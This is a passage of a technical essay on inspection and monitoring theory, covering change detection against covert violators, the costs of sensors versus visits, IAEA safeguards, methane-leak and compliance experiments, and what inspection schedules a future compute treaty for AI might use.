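Some readings are expensive, for example if each requires a laboratory analysis or a rerun of declared computing. To take fewer readings, the inspector could toss a coin every hour and take one only on heads. In the example with a shift of 0.5σ, this halves the number of readings but increases the detection delay from 48 to 85 hours.

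In *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012) use the evidence so far to decide when to skip a reading. Their rule lets the running sum become negative. While the sum is below zero, the inspector takes no readings and adds a fixed step every hour until it is back at zero. Stronger evidence of compliance therefore leads to a longer pause, and a minimum value for the sum limits how long the pause can last.

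With a step of 0.125 and a lower limit of −0.5, no pause in the example lasts more than four hours. The inspector skips about half of the readings while the inspectee complies, because the sum rises as much in a skipped hour as it falls on average with a reading. During a violation the sum is rarely negative, so pauses add only about eight hours to the delay, bringing it to roughly 56. Skipping readings doesn't increase false alarms. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System* (2014) explains that the new sum never exceeds Page's sum, so it cannot reach the threshold earlier.

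If the size of the shift is unknown, *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) proposes setting the pauses for the least favourable case while testing for every possible size.

These rules assume that the inspectee doesn't time its violation around the pauses in measurement. An inspectee who could see the pauses would violate only during them, and in the example they take up half of the time. The inspector therefore has to hide which hours it measures, for example by collecting data constantly but analysing only part of it, as with the remote readings discussed earlier.

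The inspector can also take extra readings when something looks wrong. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes a scheme in which the inspector samples at a constant rate until the cumulative sum raises an alarm, and then as fast as possible until the evidence either clears the inspectee or confirms the alarm. Yakir (1996), in *Dynamic sampling policy for detecting a change in distribution*, proved that such sampling can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, whereas Page's rule at a constant sampling rate is certain to raise one eventually. For a treaty, the extra readings could come from a second instrument or a visit, but they would have to come quickly, and their errors would have to be independent of those that caused the alarm.

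### An opponent who chooses the shift

Lorden's approximation assumes that the size of the shift is fixed. Under that assumption, the required mean time between false alarms, γ, has little effect on the detection delay because only its logarithm enters the formula. But an inspectee who knows the inspector's limit on false alarms can choose a smaller shift when that limit is stricter.

Ramtin and colleagues study such an opponent and call it covert if the average delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms, γ, rather than to its logarithm. This happens if the shift is proportional to 1/√γ or shrinks faster. A violation that is too small achieves little, so they also calculate the total damage, the shift multiplied by the average delay.

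At the illustrative plutonium plant, with one false alarm a year, the damage is the amount stolen before detection.

| Shift in the average reading | Average delay | Average amount taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 15 hours | 13 kg |
| 0.5σ | 2 days | 21 kg |
| 0.1σ | 24 days | 50 kg |
| 0.035σ | 86 days | 61 kg |
| 0.01σ | 212 days | 44 kg |

The thief does best with a shift of about 0.035σ, or 30 grams an hour, and on average takes more than seven significant quantities before the alarm. This calculation favours the inspector because it assumes the inspector knows the size of the shift and tunes the rule to it.

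The largest total is proportional to √γ. If the inspector accepts one false alarm a month, the total falls from 61 to 18 kg, and the delay for the thief's best shift falls from 86 days to a week. If the inspector accepts only a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the total rises to about 270 kg, taken over four and a half years. Tolerating more false alarms therefore helps much more against this thief than Lorden's approximation implies, although the inspector then has more of them to investigate.

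In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) prove similar results for readings taken at discrete times. They also find that the maximum damage still grows with √γ when the opponent changes the spread of the readings instead of their average.

The same calculation applies to a data centre. Suppose inspectors estimate the computing done each hour at the illustrative site of 100,000 chips, with an independent error of 10%. A hidden 1% share is then a shift of 0.1σ, which Page's rule detects after 24 days on average. The operator does best by hiding 0.35%, which would produce about 10^24 FLOP in 86 days. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would almost certainly trigger an alarm before it finished, but one of 10^24 FLOP often would not. These results require inspectors to know the honest baseline to well within half a percent of the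 site's computing, and the power measurements discussed earlier are far from that accurate.

The inspectee can do much better than keeping to one constant shift if it sees the readings and can stop and restart. Suppose it violates at 0.5σ only when the running sum is below 1, and complies otherwise. A rule tuned to 0.5σ then raises an alarm after about seven months on average, during which the inspectee violates for roughly 2,000 hours. It takes more than 40 times as much before an alarm as it would by violating at the same rate without a break.

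The inspectee can do this if it receives a copy of the data, or if the fluctuations come from its own process and it can measure them too. It cannot if the fluctuations arise inside the inspector's instrument and the readings stay secret. The inspector can also add up all the readings without resets, as with the annual material balance. Over those seven months, the hidden violations would raise that total by about 14 times its standard deviation. An inspector who uses Page's rule to detect violations quickly should therefore keep the long-run total as well.

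## When is continuous monitoring worth its cost compared with periodic visits?

A sensor costs money every day, while a visit costs money only when inspectors make the trip. If the inspector can accept a detection delay of several months, a few visits a year are enough. If violations must be detected within a few days, inspectors would have to come so often that a sensor is cheaper. The delay formula for observed visits gives a rough estimate of the delay at which the two options cost the same.

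### A break-even rule

Suppose each visit costs c and never misses a violation, while a monitoring system costs A over the accounting period T and detects any violation at once. With k evenly spaced visits, the delay is T/(k + 1). Keeping the delay to D therefore takes T/D − 1 visits, which cost c(T/D − 1). Monitoring is cheaper if A is less than this, which means that

D < cT/(A + c).

This comparison uses only a simple model derived from the delay formula. If a visit costs 1 unit and monitoring costs 30 units a year, the break-even delay is 365/31, or about 12 days. Detecting a violation within three months takes three visits a year, at a tenth of the cost of monitoring, while detecting it within a week takes 52, which cost more than monitoring. If the IAEA's conversion times are the required delays, monitoring would be worth its cost for plutonium metal (7–10 days) but not for irradiated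 fuel (1–3 months).

| Yearly cost of monitoring, in visits | Monitoring is cheaper if the delay must be below |
|---|---|
| 5 | 61 days |
| 10 | 33 days |
| 30 | 12 days |
| 100 | 4 days |

If visits miss a violation with probability β, the inspector needs more of them, and A in the formula becomes A(1 − β). With β = 0.3, the break-even delay in the example rises from 12 to 17 days. If each site needs its own monitoring system, the number of sites does not affect the comparison, because the number of systems and the required number of visits both grow in proportion to it. Hidden inspections need only about half as many checks as visits for the same average delay, so if each check cost as much as a visit, monitoring would be cheaper only for delays below about six days.

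### Alarms, outages and tampering

A real sensor takes time to detect a violation. In the earlier example with hourly readings and one false alarm a year, Page's rule took two days to detect a shift of 0.5σ. For a shift of that size, monitoring is cheaper than visits if the required delay is between two and about 12 days, but it cannot meet a shorter one. For a shift of 0.1σ, the rule took 24 days. Fifteen visits would be slightly faster and cost half as much as the sensor, provided that a visit can reveal such a small violation.

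An inspector must also visit after each alarm to find out what caused it. One false alarm a month adds 12 visits a year, which raises the cost of monitoring from 30 to 42 visits a year and lowers the break-even delay to 8.5 days. Accepting these false alarms lets the inspector use a lower alarm threshold, which cuts the time to detect the 0.1σ shift from 24 days to about nine. But 42 visits a year would achieve the same delay, so monitoring still saves nothing against a violation this small.

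Outages matter most if the inspectee can see them. A system that works 99% of the time is out of action for 3.65 days a year. An inspectee can do little with a hundred outages of less than an hour each, but a single outage of nearly four days could be long enough to empty a store. The inspector therefore needs to know how long repairs can take, as well as how often the system fails. If a repair takes ten days and the sensor then needs two more to detect the violation, the delay is 12 days and monitoring has lost its advantage over periodic visits. A detector that registers only what passes through a door would never detect a removal made during the outage.

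Tampering is more serious because the inspector may not know that the system has stopped working. Suppose the inspectee can secretly disable the sensor with probability τ, and that the violation then continues until the full inventory check. If the sensor normally takes s days to detect a violation, the average delay is

(1 − τ)s + τT.

With s = 2 days, τ = 5% and a one-year period, the average delay is 20 days, ten times the sensor's normal delay. Eighteen visits would give a slightly shorter delay and cost 18 units instead of 30. To keep the average delay below 12 days, τ would have to be below about 2.7%. An inspector can hardly measure such a small probability, since successful tampering leaves nothing to count. Laboratory attacks on the equipment can give some idea of it, but only for methods the testers think of.

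### When delay has a price

So far the inspector has had to meet a fixed delay. Suppose instead that each day of an undetected violation does harm worth w, in the same units as the cost of visits. If the inspector comes every x days and the inspectee starts just after a visit, the total cost over the period is

c(T/x − 1) + wx.

Short intervals make the visits expensive and long ones make the delay expensive. The total is lowest at

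x = √(cT/w).

If a visit costs 1 (c = 1), the period is 365 days (T = 365) and a day's delay in detecting a violation counts as much as one visit (w = 1), the best interval between visits is about 19 days and the total cost is 37. A monitoring system that costs 30 and detects a violation in two days is better, with a total cost of 32. If a day's delay counts as much as half a visit, the best interval is 27 days, and visits are better, with a total cost of 26 against 31 for monitoring. The total costs are equal when a day's delay counts as much as about 0.7 of a visit.

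Because of the square root, the interval is not very sensitive to the price of delay. An inspector who overestimates that price by a factor of four visits twice as often as necessary, which raises the combined cost of visits and delay by about 25%. This tolerance for error is useful because nobody can put a precise price on a day of secret plutonium production.

The formula assumes that a violation will happen. If it happens only with probability q, one can replace w with qw, and for q = 1% the best interval becomes ten times as long. This adjustment is reasonable for equipment failures but risky for a treaty, because an inspectee who sees inspectors come every 191 days instead of every 19 may become more likely to violate.

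### A few long visits or many short ones

The cost of a visit depends on how much inspectors do. Avenhaus and Krieger return to their example of a store with 100 seals, but now the inspectee sees the visits and has to break three seals to obtain a significant quantity. The inspector checks a random sample at each visit and has to keep the average delay over a year to 2.9 months instead of six.

Under the delay formula, 12/(1 + k(1 − β)), where k is the number of visits and 1 − β is the probability that a visit detects a violation, k(1 − β) must be about 3.14. Three visits are too few, even if they never miss a violation. Four visits are enough if each detects a violation with probability 0.78, and seven are enough if that probability is 0.45. The sampling formula for sealed items then gives the number of seals to check.

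| Visits per year | Required detection probability | Seals checked per visit | Seals checked per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 40 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 28 | 140 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 22 | 132 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 18 | 126 |

More frequent visits need fewer checks in total because checking a large share of the seals on one visit wastes checks. A sample of 40 often includes two or three of the broken seals when one would have been enough. But the yearly total cannot fall below about 105 checks, however many visits the inspector makes.

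Each extra visit also adds an overhead for travel and administration. Among these four plans, seven visits are cheapest if the overhead is less than 6 times the cost of checking a seal, six if it is 6 to 8 times that cost, five if it is 8 to 20 times, and four if it is higher.

At five minutes a seal, the range for five visits equals 40 to 100 minutes of work. Travel to most nuclear sites takes longer, which seems to favour four visits. But Avenhaus and Krieger also note that inspectors may have only two to three hours to check seals on a one-day visit. With four visits, inspectors would check 40 seals each time, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. With five, they would check 28, which takes 2 hours and 20 minutes. Each of the four visits might therefore need a second day or a second inspector, which would make five visits the better plan again.

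If the overhead of a visit to this store is equivalent to 12 seal checks, the five-visit plan is equivalent to 200 checks, or about 17 hours of an inspector's time. A camera system that meets the same 2.9-month target would be worth using only if it cost less each year, including maintenance, than those 17 hours.

### What monitoring has cost and saved the IAEA

The IAEA's published totals give only a rough idea of what a visit costs. In 2014, according to the IAEA (2015), its regular safeguards budget was €131 million and its staff spent about 13,000 calendar days in the field, or about €10,000 per field day. An extra day must cost less than that, because the budget also paid for equipment, laboratories and analysis at headquarters. If a visit takes one inspector one day, a monitoring system as useful as 30 visits a year is worth at most about €300,000 a year.

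Continuous monitoring still requires visits to install and maintain the equipment. At the end of 2019, the IAEA had 162 unattended systems, most of which measured radiation, and 1,425 cameras at 261 facilities. Its *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) states that installing, maintaining and supporting equipment in the field took 1,133 days that year, not counting travel and rest. Even if all of this work went to the cameras and unattended systems, it averaged less than one day per device.

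In 1998 the agency began having some of this equipment send data straight to headquarters. In its annual report for 2010, it estimated that remote monitoring had saved about 277 person-days of inspection. Total inspection days don't clearly show such a saving. Between 1980 and 2022, they tended to rise slightly with the number of remote data streams, even after allowing for the growth in facilities and agreements. Inspectors may have used the time they saved for other work in the field.

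Relaxing the required delay had a clearer effect. When the IAEA has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can extend the timeliness goal for spent fuel at reactors from three months to a year, which makes quarterly inspections unnecessary. Inspection days fell as the agency applied these simplified safeguards to more states. In the break-even model, a longer goal means a higher D, which reduces the number of visits without requiring a sensor.

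Visits can also suddenly require more resources. Quarantine during the COVID-19 pandemic added 2,136 calendar days to inspectors' time in the field in 2021, more than 14% of that year's total. Remote data were especially useful during the pandemic and later at nuclear sites in wartime Ukraine.

The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, radiation instruments, unattended systems and electronic seals all exceeded a target of 99% availability. It defines availability as one minus the ratio of failures to the number of times a system was in use. This measure counts a ten-minute outage the same as a ten-week one, so it cannot show how long an inspectee might have gone unobserved. Reliability has probably improved, since *Transition to CCTV surveillance for safeguards* gives a figure of 95.7% for the agency's film cameras in 1986, including human failures, though the two percentages may not measure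 quite the same thing.

Inspectors also have to review what the cameras record. The IAEA explained in 2016 that its cameras save battery power by taking still images at intervals, and that software picks out movement before inspectors review the images. With more than 1,300 cameras in 2021, IAEA staff still had a large amount of material to review.

If the images stay on site until the next visit, a camera can make that visit more likely to reveal a violation, but it doesn't make the visit happen sooner. Suppose four visits a year each detect a violation with probability 0.5, for an average delay of four months. If camera records raise this probability to 0.9, the delay falls to 2.6 months. Without the camera, the inspector would need eight visits a year to match that delay, so the camera is worth about as much as four extra visits a year. Sending the images to headquarters can shorten the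 delay further, but only if staff there review them more often than inspectors visit.

Smartt writes in *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards* that remote transmission has grown because it reduces inspection effort and cost. The obstacles she lists include hesitancy among states, the need to secure and analyze the data, and the need for reliable power and communications.

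### Evidence from methane leaks

Oil and gas companies face a similar choice in looking for methane leaks. They can survey a site a few times a year, often with infrared cameras that make the gas visible, or install sensors that measure it continuously. There is much more evidence about how well these methods perform than there is for treaty monitoring, but leaks are not deliberately timed to avoid inspection, as treaty violations can be.

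If surveys are six months apart, a leak that starts at a random moment lasts about three months before the next survey, but an inspectee who starts a violation just after a survey has the full six. Qube's *Reducing methane emissions implementing data science informed operation and maintenance work practices* compares how long leaks go undetected, an estimated 91 days under twice-yearly surveys and less than 24 hours with Qube's sensors. The same surveys would give a strategic inspectee about 182 days, so a sensor that worked equally well would cut about twice as much time. Qube also reports that the operator's monthly emissions fell by 79% over a year, but Qube sells the sensors, and the operator also changed its working practices.

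Periodic surveys work to some extent. *Large Scale Controlled Experiment Demonstrates Effectiveness of Methane Leak Detection and Repair* (2024) followed about 200 oil and gas sites and found that leaks persist and repairs last. These conditions suit periodic visits, because a leak that one survey misses is still there for the next.

More surveys don't help if the method can't detect the source. Wilde, Tyner and Johnson (2025), in *The Efficacy of Methane Leak Detection and Repair (LDAR) Programs in Practice*, analysed three years of survey reports from British Columbia. Three camera surveys a year appeared to halve the emissions they detected at fully compliant sites. But aircraft found 12 times as much methane at the same subset of sites, and four times as much even when sources that the camera surveys weren't meant to cover were excluded. In the inspection models, each visit has a new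 chance of finding what the last one missed. That isn't true of a source the camera can never detect, which only a different instrument can find.

Continuous sensors have blind spots too. *Estimating Methane Emission Durations Using Continuous Monitoring Systems* (Daniels, Jia and Hammerling, 2024) accounts for periods when the sensors detect nothing because the wind blows the gas away from them. Sensors can also miss small leaks. According to *Performance Assessment of the Earthview BluBird Continuous Emission Monitoring System*, some relatively cheap systems can reliably detect leaks of 5 to 10 kg an hour. Small leaks and unfavorable winds occur by chance in methane monitoring, but an inspectee could deliberately stay below the detection threshold and wait for the right wind. Methane results therefore probably overstate how well the same sensors would work against a deliberate violator.

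The value of monitoring also depends on how operators use the readings. GTI's *Evaluation of Emerging Methane Detection Methods* (2021) found that the same technology can prevent different amounts of methane emissions, at different costs, depending on working practices. Sensors can also be useful without fully replacing surveys. On hypothetical sites in the Permian Basin, a large US oil region, operators could put one sensor at each site, respond quickly only to the largest leak among 100 sites, and cut surveys from four to two a year while still reducing emissions by the same amount.

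### Combining sensors with random visits

A few visits can limit the damage if someone disables a sensor. Return to the system that costs 30 units, takes two days to detect a violation and has a 5% chance of succumbing to secret tampering. If the inspector adds k perfect visits, a violation behind a disabled sensor lasts at most T/(k + 1) instead of T. Leaving out false alarms, the average delay is

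(1 − τ)s + τT/(k + 1).

| Visits added to the sensor | Total cost | Average delay (days) | Visits needed for this delay without a sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20.2 | 18 |
| 1 | 31 | 11.0 | 33 |
| 4 | 34 | 5.6 | 65 |
| 11 | 41 | 3.4 | 106 |

Adding four visits to the sensor increases the cost by 13% and cuts the average delay by almost three-quarters. Without the sensor, the same four visits would leave a delay of 73 days. The combination works well because the sensor detects most violations quickly, and the visits are needed only in the rare case that it fails. If the inspector can accept a delay of three months, however, three visits are enough and the sensor is an unnecessary expense.

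A second sensor could serve as the backup instead. If each sensor has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 0.25%. But sensors at one site often share a power supply, a communications link or a software flaw, so a single act may disable both. The same act is unlikely to stop inspectors on site from doing their work.

The averages in the table assume that the inspectee doesn't know whether the tampering will work. If it can test its method first, it will violate only when it knows that the sensor won't detect the violation. The delay is then 73 days with four visits, and the sensor helps only by making such opportunities rare. An inspector should therefore choose the number of visits based on how long a violation could safely last without a sensor.

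The visits should also come at short notice, because with a month's warning the inspectee could reconnect a cable or repair a camera mount before the inspectors arrive.

Random visits can also protect sensors at many sites at once. In the two-by-two game with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, slightly more than a 10% chance of detection deters a violation. Suppose nine sites use the same type of sensor, a state has found a way to defeat it, and a violation takes one period. If the inspector visits one site at random each period and a visit always exposes tampering, each site has an 11% chance of exposure, which is enough to deter a violation. The inspector has to draw the site afresh each period.

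The IAEA uses sensors and visits together. In 2024 it still carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes greater use of both advanced technologies and better randomisation as key to effective and efficient safeguards. It also records the approval of routine remote data transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

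## Do real inspectors and inspectees behave as the models predict?

In the two-by-two game, a harsher penalty reduces inspections but not violations. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested this prediction on 196 people, half inspectors and half inspectees. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe the design and use computer simulations to try to explain the results.

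### Punishment in the laboratory

The participants first earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds in a laboratory at the University of Leipzig. In each round, two inspectees could steal from each other. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspectee had their own inspector, who could pay 5 points for a check and received 10 if it uncovered a theft. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some groups started with the low penalty and others with the high one, so practice alone couldn't explain a difference in behavior between the two penalty levels.

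Thieves kept the 5 points they stole even if they were caught, so stealing breaks even on average when inspectors check with probability 5/6 under the low penalty and 5/25 under the high one. Checking breaks even on average when inspectees steal half of the time, under either penalty.

| | Penalty of 6 points | Penalty of 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate in equilibrium | 83% | 20% |
| Actual inspection rate | lower | higher |
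| Theft rate in equilibrium | 50% | 50% |
| Actual theft rate | higher | lower |

Inspections fell when the penalty rose, as the theory predicts, but by less than predicted. Theft also fell, contrary to the theory, and it responded to the penalty more strongly than inspections did.

The inspectors' behaviour helps to explain why inspectees stole less under the high penalty. Inspectors checked so often that theft lost points on average. They wasted points by doing so, because fewer than half of the inspectees were stealing. Under the low penalty, inspectors checked so rarely that theft was profitable. The harsher penalty deterred theft because inspectors didn't cut their checks as far as their own interests required.

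Rauhut compared the choices with a learning model called fictitious play, in which each player responds to how often opponents have chosen each action so far. He concluded that people learn only slowly in this situation. Rauhut and Junker simulated players who made random errors, either only in judging what others were doing or in the whole decision. They concluded that real people make both kinds of error.

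An inspectorate with a fixed budget won't cut its visits when penalties rise either, so higher penalties should deter violations even if everyone is fully rational. The participants' errors may not carry over to governments, because the participants made quick decisions over small sums, while a government considering a violation has advisers and months to think.

### Fines and bonuses

*Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for violating a rule with bonuses for complying. Standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and that bonuses, surprisingly, increase them.

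As with the Munich ticket checks, fines reduce violations if the inspector keeps them. Suppose an inspector in Rauhut's experiment also received a 5-point fine from each thief it caught. A check would then break even at a theft rate of 5/15, or 33%, instead of 50%. If the inspector instead had to pay a 5-point bonus to each inspectee it checked and found honest, checks would break even only at a theft rate of 67%. There would be more theft in equilibrium because the bonuses make inspection more expensive.

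In the experiment, fines deterred violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted. A treaty that rewarded states for passing an inspection would therefore probably do less harm than the equilibrium suggests.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Under the US Clean Air Act, a county with too much particulate pollution faces strict limits on new factories and can lose federal money for roads. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows many monitoring sites to take a reading only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 and found that particulate pollution near 1,193 of these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on the other days.

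Weather and weekly routines can't easily explain a six-day cycle, and Zou found no such gap in pollution around sites monitored daily. Where a monitor closed, the gap disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have been running.

The gap was largest when a county had the most to lose from a bad reading. It exceeded 7% after a month with pollution above the annual limit, and there was almost no gap after a month of clean air. Local governments seem to have contributed. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. This affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can explain only a small part of the gap.

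In the models of observed visits, an inspector can announce the dates because a violation remains detectable afterwards. An air filter, however, collects particles only on the day it runs. Pollution on an unmonitored day is therefore like smuggling on a night without a patrol, and a polluter can find the safe days in a published calendar. Taken literally, the theory predicts a much larger response than 1.6%, but many counties were in no danger of breaching the limit, and many factories can't easily shut down for a day. Large gaps between monitored and unmonitored days were more common in places with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below capacity and so have more room to adjust.

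More frequent readings reduced the problem. At sites with a reading every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, though Zou found a response at those sites that were far from any daily monitor. Daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, roughly twice the $21,000 for a reading every sixth day. The EPA could also have hidden the dates with a random calendar, but it chose a fixed cycle to avoid the administrative cost.

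### Kitchens that knew the inspector was coming

In May 2020, because of the COVID-19 pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona began inspecting kitchens in hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call. Inspectors arranged these calls in advance but still visited most other food establishments without notice. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compares 619 establishments that switched to video with 13,660 that did not.

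He first tracked five violations, such as food kept at the wrong temperature, that inspectors check with a thermometer or test strip both in person and by video. Inspectors found 53% fewer of them by video, after allowing for changes at the other establishments. When surprise visits resumed, the number returned to its earlier level. Nearly all of the drop appeared in the first video inspection, before staff could have learned better hygiene from the calls. The most likely explanation is that staff corrected problems shortly before each call.

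The video format may still account for part of the 53%. Makofske chose these five violations because staff had to demonstrate compliance on camera, so the format shouldn't hide them. But staff took the readings themselves and may have had some choice over what to measure. The format matters more for violations an inspector would notice by looking around the kitchen. According to Makofske's 2025 revision, detected violations of all kinds fell by 41%, probably partly because inspectors missed some over video.

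The first surprise visit afterwards avoids this difficulty, because inspectors had returned to their pre-pandemic methods. They found 28% more violations than before the pandemic, which suggests that kitchens had become less careful while inspections were easy to prepare for. By the second surprise visit, the excess had almost disappeared.

Not every kitchen relaxed its standards. Among higher-risk establishments with serious violations in 2018, the first surprise visit found about 31–46% more violations than before, depending on how serious the earlier record was. Establishments with a perfect record that year showed no significant change. The deterrence models assume an inspectee violates whenever it expects to gain, but some of these kitchens evidently had other reasons to comply. Makofske proposes moving some inspections from low-risk kitchens with clean records to high-risk ones with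 bad records.

If announcing the dates of treaty visits reduced detection by as much as 53%, the chance of detection at each visit in the earlier example of two visits a year would fall from 70% to 33%, and the average delay would rise from 5 to 7.2 months. The inspector would need five visits to bring the average delay back below 5 months.

This is probably too pessimistic for violations that take time to undo. In an earlier study of Las Vegas buildings with several kitchens, Makofske found fewer violations at kitchens that inspectors reached second or later, and most of the difference was in problems that staff can fix quickly. A state can't replace stolen plutonium in an hour, though a few weeks' notice might be enough to hide the loss.

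### Deterrence that outlasts an inspection

A conviction can also change the behaviour of others. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) cites studies in which bread manufacturers reduced their mark-ups after price-fixing prosecutions, and paper mills cut water pollution after the authorities fined nearby mills. Drink-driving also fell after police crackdowns. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman calls a reduction that continues after enforcement ends "residual deterrence".

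Repeating the two-by-two game doesn't produce this effect, because each round has the same equilibrium whatever happened before. Dilmé and Garrett add a start-up cost, which a regulator pays when it begins inspecting after a pause. For example, it may have to hire specialists or study an unfamiliar industry.

Suppose an inspection costs the regulator 1, starting up costs another 2, and a conviction is worth 10. In a single round, a regulator that is already inspecting breaks even if firms violate 10% of the time, while one that has to start up breaks even only at 30%. The equilibrium violation rate therefore depends on whether firms think the regulator is already active.

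Firms in the model see convictions but not inspections. After a conviction, they know that the regulator has paid the start-up cost and is probably still inspecting, so they violate less. The regulator keeps inspecting for a while, even though it catches few violators, because it would have to pay the start-up cost again to resume after stopping. As time passes without another conviction, firms think it increasingly likely that inspections have stopped, and violations return to their original level. The drop in violations after a conviction disappears as the start-up cost approaches zero.

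This regulator wants convictions, whereas a treaty inspector would prefer compliance. Dilmé and Garrett find that the same cycle can occur if the regulator cares only about deterrence. But in that case there are also equilibria in which it never inspects, because nobody would expect a conviction to lead to more inspections.

If a treaty fixes the number of visits, the inspector can't choose whether to continue or stop, so this mechanism would hardly operate. Deterrence could still last, because inspectees who don't know how likely they are to be caught may raise their estimate after a recent detection, much as the kitchens in Maricopa County seem to have done after surprise visits.

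### What inspectorates use in practice

The IAEA developed short-notice random inspections for fuel plants when its duties were growing but its budget was not. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1995) describes the procedure. The operator declares the contents of each item before knowing whether an inspection will take place, and newly declared items stay available for an agreed time. Inspectors can then use the items they check to draw conclusions about the rest.

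Suppose a plant declares its output weekly and keeps that output on site for a week, and inspectors come in ten randomly chosen weeks of the year. An operator that falsifies the declarations in four weeks has a 59% chance of an inspection in at least one of them. If the operator knew the ten dates, it could falsify only in the other 42 weeks and face no risk. It could also avoid the risk, even with random dates, if it could wait to see whether inspectors were coming before making each declaration.

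IAEA and Westinghouse staff tried the procedure at a US plant that makes fuel from low-enriched uranium. A trial with a cooperative operator can show whether the procedure is workable, but not how well it deters a state that wants to cheat.

Surprise visits have also uncovered problems at more sensitive sites. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that an unannounced IAEA visit to Iran's Fordow enrichment plant found modifications that Iran should have declared. Iran's decision to produce highly enriched uranium there had led to stricter monitoring, including possible snap inspections. The agency also had regular access to the plant, so a later routine visit might have found the same changes.

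Security games, which are closely related to inspection games, have been used more directly. In these games, a defender commits to a random patrol plan, and an attacker studies the plan before choosing a target. In 2007 Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomise its road checkpoints and dog patrols. The US Coast Guard introduced a similar program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston in 2011. PROTECT models attackers as usually preferring better targets but sometimes making mistakes, which fits the laboratory evidence better than perfect rationality does.

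PROTECT's developers compared patrols before and after its introduction and found the new ones harder to predict. A team playing attackers also judged them a better deterrent. These tests are useful, but they can't measure how many real attacks the patrols prevented.

There is much less documented evidence for inspection games over time. Avenhaus and Krieger write that they know of no real applications for some of the problems in their 2020 monograph. They found none in the open literature for the models of customs patrols and smugglers, though they suspect that some remain confidential. Part of the difficulty is that a schedule in continuous time might require an inspection at 2:17 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody will let the inspector into the plant. Practitioners may also be unsure which assumptions fit their problem, or change their minds during the analysis.

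Because there are so few applications, there is no public record of a schedule from these models deterring more violations than the one it replaced. This doesn't show that the schedules are bad, since inspectorates may never have tried them. An inspectorate could test this by using a model's schedule at some sites and its usual one at others, and asking a team of its own staff to plan violations against both.

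## What inspection schedule would the models give a compute treaty?

By December 2026 no treaty limited the computing used for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with a meeting due by November. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents and expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither step would let one state check how the other uses its chips.

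The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little more than incident notices. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Such a system relies on self-reporting and has no inspector. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI risk company Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and that the technology to verify China's compliance doesn't exist yet.

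A national law could require an annual audit of AI companies. In the models, this is a full inventory check with no interim inspections, so a violation can go undetected for a year. In that time, 10,000 hidden chips, a tenth of the illustrative site, could do 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for twelve runs of 10^25 FLOP. Some laboratories have pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. An evaluator there every day could notice a violation within days, but only in the systems the company opens up, and a company can drop a pledge more easily than it can escape a law. A rival government would have little reason to trust either arrangement unless it had a say in who did the checking.

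Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every hour of chip time by type of work and publish the totals. They argue that, with extra auditing, the error in those totals could stay at about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to check the slowdown in their example, which cuts the share of computing that goes to improving AI capabilities from 66% to 20%. The method is less useful against a secret training run, because an operator that could hide 6% of the illustrative site's computing would reach 10^24 FLOP in five days and 10^25 in 48 days.

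### What the main proposals prescribe

The main proposals for a treaty focus more on what inspectors should examine than on how often they should visit. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, and these could give states some assurance with little preparation.

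In an inspection game, a whistleblower acts like a hidden inspection on a date that neither side controls. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret run before it finished, at least one would do so 66% of the time. The 30% figure is invented, and all three could fail together if a state gave the work to a small, loyal team.

Scher and Thiergart begin with what inspectors could do immediately: visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. They favour controlling how the chips are used by capping the data rate in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The cap would let through enough data to answer text queries but too little for large-scale training. Inspectors can check cables more easily than computations, but an operator could add a cable after one visit and remove it before the next.

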